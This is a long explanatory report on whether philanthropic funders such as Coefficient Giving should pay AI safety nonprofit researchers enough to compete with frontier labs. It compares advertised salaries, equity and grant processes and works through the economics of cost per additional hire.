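# Should philanthropy pay AI safety nonprofits enough to compete with frontier labs?

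## Who employs AI safety researchers and who pays for them

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. Some test what new models can do before the public gets them. Others look for ways to train models to behave well, or to catch and contain those that misbehave.

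Four kinds of employer hire AI safety researchers. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have their own safety teams. Nonprofits also employ researchers. METR measures how long and how hard a task AI agents can complete. Redwood Research works on AI control, safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. FAR.AI does technical research and runs programmes to bring people into the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the field's oldest organisations.

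Universities employ professors and students, whose work is often funded by outside grants. Ohio State University, for instance, lists a $500,000 award to three of its faculty for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Governments have set up institutes to test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes these institutes as small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. The UK institute also funds research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million to give, some of it from OpenAI, and typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project.

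All four recruit from much the same pool. MATS, a training programme for would-be safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that those alumni make up a meaningful portion of safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Coefficient gave the programme its first $250,000 in 2019, so philanthropists already help to train people whom the labs then hire.

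Employers differ in the kinds of pay they offer as well as the amount. *Base salary* is the fixed yearly cash pay in an employment contract. *Equity* means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. *Total compensation* is the yearly value of base salary, bonus, equity and benefits. A charity has no shares to give, so a nonprofit that matched a lab's base salary could still fall far short on total compensation. Berger writes that total compensation for safety staff at the big AI companies can reach millions of dollars a year.

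### From donor to payslip

Suppose a nonprofit in California asks Coefficient Giving for money to hire three more researchers. Its director draws up a budget that includes their salaries and the related taxes and benefits. A grantmaker then investigates the request. According to Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process*, this stage typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the nonprofit's time, and the two sides discuss how much the nonprofit wants and how it would use grants of different sizes. That discussion is partly about pay, because the nonprofit could use a bigger grant to hire more researchers or more expensive ones.

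The grantmaker writes up the case for senior colleagues, who occasionally want the proposal changed, for instance by "adding funding for a new hire", one of Coefficient's own examples. By September 2026 Coefficient had reduced this review so that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker, as its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

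Coefficient generally sends a grant recommendation to another body, which runs the legal checks and pays the grant. That body is either the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Coefficient's main donors, or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which donors give irrevocably and from which they recommend grants later. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approves are paid, and in 2024 the median wait for an American nonprofit was 22 days.

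The nonprofit sets salaries only at this stage. Its board typically decides the director's pay and approves a pay scale or a total for wages. The director makes offers within that scale or total, and the researcher signs a contract with the nonprofit, not the funder.

A funder still has plenty of influence over pay. Most obviously, it decides how large a budget it will accept, and a board cannot approve a pay scale that the grants do not cover. A funder can also tell grantees to ask for more, as Coefficient now does. The September post describes encouraging grantees to think about larger budgets, including "higher salaries to compete for top talent". Berger had already written in his March letter that Coefficient would not match the companies' total compensation, but that it was considering changes to make its own pay more competitive and expected to support others in the field in doing the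 same. Coefficient's own pay also matters to grantees because both hire from the same pool.

Grant terms also affect what a nonprofit can pay. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee that wants to adjust its budget after the award takes the request to its program officer, and Coefficient may have to amend the grant. A nonprofit that decides to raise everyone's pay partway through a grant may therefore need its funder's consent. Coefficient typically limits indirect expenses (overheads such as administration) to 15% of direct costs, or 10% at universities. Salaries also continue after a grant ends. Coefficient's recent grantmaking includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A board that raises pay on the basis of a two-year grant is relying on its renewal,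 since cutting salaries later is much harder than never having raised them.

When a funder supports an independent researcher, it sets the pay itself, because the researcher has no board and the grant is the pay. People disagree about what that pay should be compared with. Commenters on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a report from a fund that supported many individuals, argued over which university salaries made a fair comparison. One thought Berkeley's salaries were a better reference than those of campuses in cheaper places.

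### The funders and their totals

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). The new name reflects a move from working primarily with one donor to working with several, according to its press release. Good Ventures still provided most of the money in 2025, when other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes.

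The fullest public count of who gives what is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform that is itself one of the smaller funders. It tries to count AI safety money only, and its compiler warns that many of the figures are best guesses. These are the larger funders as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money |
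|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Major donors whom Longview advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors, none dominant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
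| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

The top three rows need checking against what the funders themselves have published, and none of them comes through quite intact.

The bulletin's $409 million for Coefficient combines the public grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024, for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a description that doesn't mention AI policy. Technical safety research alone, the part closest to this report's subject, received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The two sources agree on 2026. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to the same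 AI work this year, and that it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As late as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

That billion is easy to confuse with the $1 billion that Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare, or with the $2 billion that it is on track to give to all causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Since grants like Redwood's run for several years, a good part of the money committed in 2026 will pay salaries in 2027 and after.

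Longview's $60 million figure for 2025 looks reliable, though Longview mostly recommends grants to donors rather than giving its own money. Its later figure of over $75 million covers all its giving, including work on nuclear weapons. The $200 million figure for 2026 is less certain. It was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and the most recent wording Manifund found was only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger".

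The OpenAI Foundation's safety funding is the hardest to estimate. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025. The zero for 2025 refers only to AI safety. That December the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The $250 million for 2026 is Manifund's estimate, not a pledge. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of models. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Its plan to invest at least $1 billion over a year covers every programme, from curing diseases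 to community projects. A separate $250 million commitment, described in NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*, is not for safety research.

### One funder's weight

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of all the 2025 funding listed in the bulletin, including money from smaller funders, or 69% using Coefficient's own lower figure. Its expected share falls to about 54% in 2026, but much of that fall comes from the guess about the OpenAI Foundation. Excluding that guess, the share is about 62%. These percentages are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice and has no 2025 figure for Astralis.

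AI safety funding probably depends on a few people more than it appears to. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he is among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. Longview gives advice independently of Coefficient, but received a general support grant of nearly $16 million from it in October 2024, when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient and one of its grantees, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

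In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient's staff acknowledged that their organisation and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. They asked other donors to fund the field too and correct the two organisations' blind spots.

If Coefficient decides that research nonprofits should pay more, salaries can rise at many of them at once, including those that compete for the same recruits. Nonprofits that rely on other donors then have to raise pay too or lose people. If Coefficient decides against higher pay, a nonprofit that disagrees has few other funders to turn to. When a smaller funder pays for raises at one grantee, the people most likely to move there may be staff at other safety nonprofits, in which case the field gains little.

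Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single funder. A nonprofit at that limit cannot let Coefficient pay for a raise alone, even if Coefficient is willing. If the raise costs $2 million a year, roughly half has to come from other funders. A Coefficient grantmaker concedes in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that such money is scarcer. The grantmaker adds that good organisations also stay short of funds because Coefficient lacks the staff to look at every request.

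### The choice

Even with a billion dollars to commit, Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals, so spending more on salaries leaves less for other work. Kairos, a nonprofit that brings new people into AI safety, is using a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient to hire more people. Its staff doubled in six months, and it plans to double it again in the next six.

If a nonprofit with a fixed staff budget raises its spending per researcher by a quarter, it can employ a fifth fewer people. For example, a hypothetical annual budget of $10 million would cover 25 researchers at $400,000 each, or 20 at $500,000. The higher rate is the better use of the money only if those 20, who may be more capable or may stay longer, do more good than the 25 would have done. If the nonprofit cannot find 25 people worth hiring at the lower rate, the comparison is with however many it can find,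 plus whatever the leftover money could do.

The leftover money could go to computing power for experiments, a new organisation, or a different cause. Coefficient has tried to weigh such uses by the rule, set out in Berger's letter, that an extra dollar should do about as much good wherever it goes. A funder with a fixed sum can pay each researcher more, pay for more researchers at the current rate, or fund something else.

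## How large the pay gap is

People who say a safety nonprofit should pay what the labs pay may mean that it should match a lab's base salary, its total compensation with shares valued at their price on the day the researcher signs, or what the researcher would have ended up with once the shares had risen.

The size of the pay gap depends on whether one compares base salaries or total compensation, and on how much the lab's shares rise. METR already comes close to matching the labs' base salaries, at least for experienced researchers. But if a lab's offer is half salary and half shares, a nonprofit would have to pay twice the lab's base salary to match it, and about six times that salary if the shares then rose as fast as Anthropic's valuation recently did.

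### METR's salaries

METR has published more about its pay than most safety nonprofits, and its advertised salaries have risen steeply. In an undated notice, apparently from late 2023 or early 2024, METR offered researchers $158,000–276,000. By December 2025 the range was $250,000–450,000, judging by a job-board copy of METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. A copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* shows the same range in March 2026. By June METR (2026) was offering a base salary of $285,548–503,116 on its own job feed, and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* still listed that range in August.

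Those three ranges exaggerate the rise at the top of the scale. In May 2024 METR was already offering up to $365,000 for research scientists and $420,000 for research engineers, so the highest salary on offer has risen by only about a fifth since then. The bottom has risen much more, from $158,000 for scientists and $180,000 for engineers to about $286,000 for both. Some of that increase may come from METR hiring more experienced people rather than paying the same people more.

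METR is also open to paying "much higher" than its published range for "very experienced and exceptional researchers", though it doesn't give a figure.

### How the labs' salaries compare

METR's *Careers* page lists "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" as its first benefit. Whether those salaries are competitive depends on the lab and the researcher's seniority.

The closest comparison at OpenAI is probably *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, a job preparing for AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI also advertises a job reducing other severe risks from its models. Anthropic has several relevant openings. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* involves experiments on how models misbehave and how to control them, while *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) involves detecting misuse. People hired for *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* choose their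 own projects on a new team that tries out safety methods. Google DeepMind's counterparts are *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* and the much more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*.

| Employer and role | Advertised base salary | Range as of |
|---|---|---|
| METR, member of technical staff | $286,000–503,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement safety | $380,000–500,000 | October 2026 |
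| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–445,000 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, safeguards | $350,000–500,000 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, safeguards labs | $350,000–850,000 | April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | $174,000–253,000 | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–365,000 | June 2026 |

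On base salary alone, METR's claim mostly holds up. A researcher in the middle of each employer's salary range would earn about $394,000 at METR, $425,000 on Anthropic's alignment science team and $440,000 on OpenAI's self-improvement team. The *pay discount*, the share of their best outside offer that a person gives up by working at a nonprofit, would be 7% against Anthropic and 10% against OpenAI.

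Google DeepMind advertises much lower base salaries than METR. METR's minimum for a researcher is higher than Google DeepMind's maximum for a research engineer. Google's 15% target bonus for that job raises the maximum to about $291,000, only slightly above METR's minimum.

METR's pay is less competitive at the bottom of its range, where its minimum is about $64,000 below Anthropic's and $94,000 below that of OpenAI's self-improvement team. It also publishes no salary comparable to the $850,000 at the top of Anthropic's range for safeguards labs.

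The gap in base salary used to be wider. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* role at $280,000–600,000. A month later, METR's minimum salary was at most 64% of Anthropic's, and its maximum was at most 70%. METR's minimum is now 82% of Anthropic's for alignment science, and their maximums are nearly the same.

The gap could widen again quickly, because the labs also change their salaries. In January 2026 the base salary for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was $315,000–340,000, well below METR's maximum of $450,000. By March Anthropic had raised its maximum to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) listed $310,000–460,000 in January for a job on the preparedness team, which works on the most severe risks. In June OpenAI offered $295,000–445,000 for the self-improvement job on the same team, and by mid-October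 it had raised that to $380,000–500,000. A nonprofit that matches the labs' salaries at the start of a two-year grant may be behind again within months.

Advertised ranges don't show where in the range people end up. Visa filings give some idea of actual salaries, because American employers must declare what they pay skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider's analysis of filings from the first quarter of 2025, gives an average of $387,500 for 14 Anthropic employees and $292,115 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI. These figures exclude equity and signing bonuses, cover few people, and aren't specific to safety researchers. But the OpenAI average suggests that METR could have matched the base salaries of many of OpenAI's technical staff.

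### What other nonprofits paid

METR is probably not typical. The broadest evidence on other organisations comes from Ryan Kidd of MATS, who collected pay data for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations while MATS was reviewing its own salaries.

American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. They must name their officers, directors and key employees on it, along with the best-paid of their other staff who earn over $100,000. Kidd gathered pay figures for 2019 to 2023 from ProPublica's database of these returns. He found that pay was generally high, and that the most common level in 2023 was about $178,000.

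That figure leaves out many staff who earned less than $100,000. Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians because the data seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people have lower salaries and a few earn far more. This isn't fully convincing, because a curve fitted to the people on the forms can't show how many are missing. The form also leaves out many well-paid researchers. Apart from officers and key employees, a charity lists only its five best-paid staff, so one with 20 researchers earning $200,000 each might list only five of them.

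Kidd's choice of organisations also affects the result. He reasonably left out OpenAI's nonprofit, because its highest-paid people worked for the company. He kept Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), although its best-paid staff were probably on a separate company's payroll and so missing from the tax return. He also included effective altruism organisations that do no AI research, so the $178,000 figure does not measure researchers' pay specifically.

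Perhaps Kidd's most useful finding for funders is that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid inconsistent amounts for equivalent roles. He suspected that differences in funding were the main cause, though inconsistent pay policies may have played a part. If he was right, some of the pay gap between nonprofits and labs in those years resulted from funders' decisions rather than from what nonprofits thought a researcher was worth.

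These figures are out of date. METR's current minimum for researchers is 60% higher than the 2023 mode in Kidd's compilation, and Anthropic's is nearly double that mode. Charities' 2024 returns have since come due, but the compilation doesn't include them. It is unclear how far other nonprofits have followed METR.

### Adding the shares

Equity makes up much of the pay gap, but it is the part with the least public evidence. None of the labs' job postings gives its dollar value. OpenAI offers "generous equity" and, for eligible staff, a performance bonus. Anthropic says only that its package includes equity and benefits. Berger's remark about packages in the millions is about the most specific evidence available, but he didn't give a typical figure or say whether he valued the shares at their price when granted or at their later value.

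Equity can create a large pay gap even when base salaries are equal. Suppose a lab offers a researcher a base salary of $400,000 plus $400,000 a year in equity, and a nonprofit offers a salary of $400,000. The nonprofit matches the lab's base salary but pays half as much in total, with the equity valued at signing.

The gap grows if the lab's shares rise. Technology companies often promise new employees several years' worth of shares and set the number of shares using the price at the start, so the employee gains from any later rise. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in mid-2026, a multiple of about 5.3. If the lab's shares rose by that multiple, the $400,000 of equity would become $2.12 million. The lab's yearly package would then be worth $2.52 million, and the nonprofit's salary would be about 16% of it.

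| Change in share price | Lab pay per year | Nonprofit pay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares become worthless | $400,000 | 100% |
| Price halves | $600,000 | 67% |
| No change | $800,000 | 50% |
| Price doubles | $1.2 million | 33% |
| Price rises 5.3 times | $2.52 million | 16% |

The 16% is somewhat too low, because a company's valuation can rise faster than its share price. Companies usually issue new shares when they raise money, and the valuation includes those shares. If new shares made up 15% of the company by the end, each old share would have risen to about 4.5 times its starting price rather than 5.3, and the nonprofit would be paying 18%. Tax would also change the figures, since the researcher may owe different rates on salary and on gains from shares.

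The gap also depends on when the researcher joined. Someone who signed with the lab before the share price rose gets the whole gain, while someone who signs afterwards gets $400,000 of shares at the new price, and therefore far fewer of them. To hire the later researcher, the nonprofit has to compete with a lab offer worth $800,000, which could end up worth more or less depending on the share price. It would be a mistake to quote 16% as the gap facing a new graduate in late 2026, or to assume that the shares will rise fivefold again.

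For people already at the lab, the 16% figure is much more accurate. Suppose the researcher had joined before the share price rose, with four years' worth of shares, and wanted to leave after one year. They would give up the remaining three years' worth, which was $1.2 million at the original price and is about $6.4 million at the new one. No plausible charity salary would make up for that. But they would keep the first year's shares, now worth about $2 million, and may therefore care less about their next salary. A rise in the share price can make lab staff harder to recruit at first and easier a few years later, once they have received most of the shares they were promised.

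Shares are also less certain than salary. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits it, and the price may fall while they wait. A cautious researcher could reasonably value $400,000 of such shares at well under that. Google DeepMind pays in shares of a listed company, so its staff can see what they are worth and sell them on any trading day. Since Google DeepMind advertises the lowest base salaries of the three labs, much of its pay advantage over METR presumably comes from those shares.

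The three comparisons lead to very different budgets for the nonprofit. Paying 25 researchers $400,000 each takes $10 million a year. Matching the lab's total compensation would take $20 million a year at signing, and $63 million after the shares rise 5.3-fold. The nonprofit can't sensibly base its pay policy on the last figure, because nobody knows it until after the shares have risen.

### Junior staff, senior staff and the largest offers

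The gap probably grows with seniority, because equity and bonuses tend to make up more of senior people's pay at technology companies. The two Google DeepMind jobs fit this pattern, with a target bonus of 15% for the research engineer and 25% for the senior staff scientist.

For junior researchers, the difference in base salary may matter more than the shares. METR's minimum is 18% below Anthropic's, and most nonprofits probably start lower than METR. But these aren't really entry-level jobs, since METR wants experienced people for its research role and Anthropic asks for four years' experience for its safeguards job. It is harder to find out what a 23-year-old fresh from a training programme could get from a lab or a typical nonprofit, and Kidd's data misses many of the lowest-paid staff.

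For the most senior researchers, METR's published maximum of $503,000 is 59% of the $850,000 at the top of Anthropic's safeguards labs range, excluding any shares. METR might pay an exceptional person more, so the gap in base salary could be smaller.

In 2024, METR's salary range for a *Head of People* was $275,000–315,000, or roughly $180,000–240,000 for a less senior hire. That was well below the $420,000 it would pay its best research engineers that year. A head of personnel or finance may never have had an offer from a frontier lab, in which case the lab's pay is the wrong comparison. A research director who could lead a team at Anthropic is closer to the senior scientist's position.

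The offers that made headlines in 2025 were far larger than any of these. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Altman is a rival of Meta, and he was describing its largest offers, made to a small number of people it wanted for a new "superintelligence" team. A $100 million bonus would pay 250 researchers $400,000 each for a year. Funders can ignore these offers when setting pay for safety researchers, because nearly all of those researchers are choosing between a nonprofit and the sort of job that labs advertise.

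## What an additional researcher costs and is worth

A nonprofit that raises its pay to attract recruits generally has to give the same raise to the researchers it already employs, many of whom would have stayed anyway. An additional researcher therefore costs much more than one salary.

Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $250,000 each, or $5 million a year in total, and can't find anyone else good enough who will work for that salary. It raises everyone's pay to $400,000 and five more people join, which brings the pay bill to $10 million. The *cost per additional researcher* is the increase in the whole pay bill divided by the number of researchers the organisation gains or keeps as a result. Here that is $5 million divided by five, or $1 million a year. Each recruit's own salary accounts for $400,000 of that, and the other $600,000 is a fifth of what the nonprofit spends on raises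 for the original 20.

Economists have a general formula for the cost of one more worker:

w(1 + 1/ε)

Here w is current pay and ε is the *supply elasticity*, the percentage rise in the number of people willing to take the job when its pay rises 1%. The first part, w, is the new person's salary. The rest, w/ε, is the cost of raises for everyone else. On a team of 20, one more person is a 5% increase. If the elasticity is 0.5, pay has to rise by 10% to attract that person, and a 10% raise for 20 people costs as much as two salaries. If current pay is $400,000, the next researcher would cost $500,000 with an elasticity of 4, $800,000 with an elasticity of 1, and $1.2 million with an elasticity of 0.5.

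In the example, a 60% raise produced 25% more researchers, an elasticity of about 0.42. At the starting salary, the formula gives $850,000, less than the $1 million above, because it holds exactly only for small raises. For a large raise, each additional researcher costs the new salary ($400,000) plus the old salary divided by the elasticity ($600,000), or $1 million in total.

The $1 million is also an average. If a given percentage rise in pay has the same effect on recruitment at every pay level, the first recruit costs about $820,000 and the fifth about $1.2 million. A funder who values a researcher at $1 million a year should therefore stop at the third recruit, with pay at about $336,000.

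All this assumes that nobody would have left. If four of the original 20 would have gone to labs without the raise, and the nonprofit couldn't have replaced them, the alternative to 25 people at $10 million is 16 people at $4 million. The raise then gains or keeps nine researchers for $6 million, or about $667,000 each. If the nonprofit could have replaced two of the four at the old salary, the figure is about $786,000. To judge whether a raise is worthwhile, a board needs to know how many people it is losing, how easily it can replace them, and how many recruits turn it down.

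### Paying only the recruits more

The nonprofit could avoid most of this cost by paying the five recruits $400,000 and keeping everyone else at $250,000. Its payroll would be $7 million, and each additional researcher would cost $400,000.

The obvious danger is that the original 20 find out. METR publishes its salary ranges, so staff at a nonprofit like it would see what new colleagues could earn. Managers do worry about this. When a 2017 survey asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how they might spend more on attracting people, about a third worried that a higher salary for a new hire would force them to raise everyone else's. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and much of AI safety's early staff and money came from it.)

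| What the nonprofit does | Researchers | Pay bill | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pay at $250,000 | 20 | $5M | – |
| Raises everyone to $400,000 | 25 | $10M | $1M |
| Pays only the recruits $400,000 | 25 | $7M | $400,000 |
| The same, and two of the 20 resign over it | 23 | $6.5M | $500,000 |
| The same, and four of the 20 resign over it | 21 | $6M | $1M |

Under unequal pay, an additional researcher costs less than under the general raise until four of the original 20 resign. By then, the nonprofit has grown by only one person and lost four who knew the work. The table also leaves out people who stay but stop helping the newcomers.

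A middle course is to raise pay only for staff who have offers from labs. This costs less than a general raise, but it gives everyone a reason to seek an offer, and some will accept the one they get. Paying more for a more senior post is easier to defend because colleagues can see a reason for the difference.

### Who would move for money

There seems to be no public estimate of how much higher pay would increase the supply of AI safety researchers, so people guess. One sceptical guess, from debates within effective altruism, is that doubling pay would bring in only about 10% more people. At that rate, a team of 20 paid $250,000 each would become a team of 22 paid $500,000 each, at a cost of $3 million per additional researcher. If a 20% raise were enough to attract the same two people, each would cost $800,000. The debate over whether higher pay is worthwhile is largely about the cost of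 each additional researcher.

The sceptical guess does fit poorly with how people behave. Anyone who cared that little about money would give away most of a raise, probably to organisations much like their employer, but few people seem to do this. If they did, much of the money would return to the field, and a raise would cost it far less than it appears to.

*Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer who donates to MIRI, considers where the additional people would come from. Some already agree with the mission but work in industry, perhaps so that they can donate. A few of them may not know that some nonprofits pay well. Others want a house within reach of a Bay Area office, or children, or enough savings to change course later. The essay adds that several years at a nonprofit can make it harder for an engineer to get back into a good technology job, and that the lost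 future earnings may be larger than the pay cut.

According to the essay, higher pay probably wouldn't sway people who know about the cause and doubt it. The essay suggests that it is more likely to attract engineers who have never heard of the cause, because people would talk online about a charity that paid like a big technology company, and some readers would turn out to share its aims. Some applicants would only pretend to share them, which the next section discusses.

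However, the essay mostly compares a nonprofit with an ordinary technology company, where the work has little to do with AI risk. A safety researcher's best alternative in 2026 is often a safety job at a lab. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger admits that some people the organisation tries to recruit think such jobs do about as much good as its own. A person who would give up half their pay to do useful work has no reason to give up anything if the better-paid job is equally useful. Pay therefore probably matters more to the most committed people than the sceptics suppose. Persuading recruits that its work is more useful may also bring a nonprofit a better return than offering them another $50,000.

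Experienced people face a wider pay gap and more often have children and mortgages, so low pay tends to leave a nonprofit with plenty of young applicants and few who could lead a team. Even if the overall elasticity is low, it may be higher among the people nonprofits find hardest to hire, provided the raise is large enough to affect their decisions.

### What labs offer besides pay

People also go to labs for reasons other than pay. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, gives several in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He was going to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thought this document might matter in ways nobody could yet foresee, and that he was especially well placed to work on it. He had written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted direct contact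 with it. He also expected to learn a great deal, even if he didn't stay.

People seldom say in public that they moved for the money, so this is weak evidence about how much pay mattered. Carlsmith does acknowledge that a lab salary and shares could distort his judgement, and says he will try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But a nonprofit couldn't have offered him the same job at any salary, because only Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's instructions. Two of his former teammates went to nonprofits the same year, Tom Davidson to Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood.

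Labs also have models that outsiders can't normally use. One experiment in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* needed an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. A nonprofit could do that work only if a lab gave it access to such a model.

Computing power is different, because a nonprofit can buy it. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets too. A recruit who hesitates mainly because a lab has more chips may be persuaded more by $150,000 of computing than by $150,000 of pay. The computing also costs the nonprofit less overall, because it doesn't have to give everyone on the staff the same amount.

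When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he agreed to get its approval before publishing anything about his work there, though he can write freely about other matters if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also takes seriously the worry that too many people in the field already work at Anthropic. Part of the value of a nonprofit job is that researchers can criticise a lab without risking their jobs or the value of their shares.

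### What difference a hire makes

If a nonprofit spends $1 million to gain a researcher, the benefit is the difference between what happens with the hire and what would have happened without it. Suppose a well-informed funder would pay $1.5 million a year for the researcher's work at the nonprofit. Whether the hire is worth the money then depends largely on what the researcher was doing before.

For a physicist or computer security expert whose old job was unrelated to AI risk, nearly all of the $1.5 million is a gain. Some of it is lost during the months or years they spend learning the field.

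A recruit from a lab's safety team was already doing useful work. If that work was worth $1.2 million and the lab leaves the post empty, the move adds only $300,000. If the lab hires a replacement whose work there is worth $1 million, the move adds $1.3 million, minus the value of what the replacement would have done otherwise. Much of the gain may disappear if the replacement comes from another safety nonprofit.

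Hiring from a lab's capabilities team, which makes models more powerful, is the most disputed case. People who think that such work endangers everyone would count taking a researcher away from it as a further benefit. But labs have the money to replace the researcher quickly, so the work may slow very little. People also disagree about how much harm a lab does. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but also thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that its technology will destroy humanity's future.

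When a safety nonprofit hires a researcher from another safety nonprofit, the field gains only the difference between how useful that person is in the two jobs. If the same funder pays for both organisations, it may just have raised its own costs.

The value of a raise also depends on the nonprofit's next-best candidate. If someone nearly as good would have taken the job at the old salary, the raise bought only the difference between the two. A funder could investigate this fairly cheaply by asking each grantee where its last ten recruits came from, where the people who turned it down went, and whom it hired instead.

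### What employers say a hire is worth

Several surveys have asked organisations to put a price on their staff. In 2018, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, asked organisations how much money would fully compensate them for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The answers were usually over $1 million for someone senior and several hundred thousand dollars for someone junior.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives several reasons why the answers were so high. Some organisations can raise money easily, so they would demand a lot of it to give up a hire. A funder with other uses for the money shouldn't copy that price. The question was also about people the organisation had already recruited, and losing one would mean running another hiring round, which takes senior staff time. An organisation with an empty post still has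 to do that work, so it should subtract the value of that time from the value of the hire. Respondents also had to imagine that the person would stop working altogether, whereas a researcher who goes to a lab keeps working.

The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered effective altruism organisations in general, and its respondents may not be representative. On one question, about how much more money organisations could use, the published total and average imply that only 11 answered. But the survey usefully separated the value of filling a post from the value of getting the best candidate:

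| Average value to the organisation | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Making a hire rather than leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Getting the first choice rather than the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |

For junior staff, these values are far too low to justify a general raise like the one in the example. Even if $272,222 is the value of a single year's work, it is below the $667,000 that an additional researcher costs when the raise also prevents departures. A senior hire, valued at $1.45 million, might justify the raise, but not if that value covers two or more years of work and each year costs $1 million.

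If the nonprofit can fill the post anyway and wants a better candidate, the smaller numbers apply. An extra $150,000 a year in salary would use up the $455,278 advantage of a first-choice senior candidate in about three years, and the $88,737 advantage of a first-choice junior candidate in about seven months. These averages are too uncertain to set a salary by, but they suggest that extra money is better spent on a few senior posts than on everyone.

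### Whether money or people are scarce

Coefficient Giving reports that MATS, a programme for people who want to become safety researchers, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants. There is clearly no shortage of applicants at this level, so higher pay for beginners would probably increase the number of applicants more than it improved the work.

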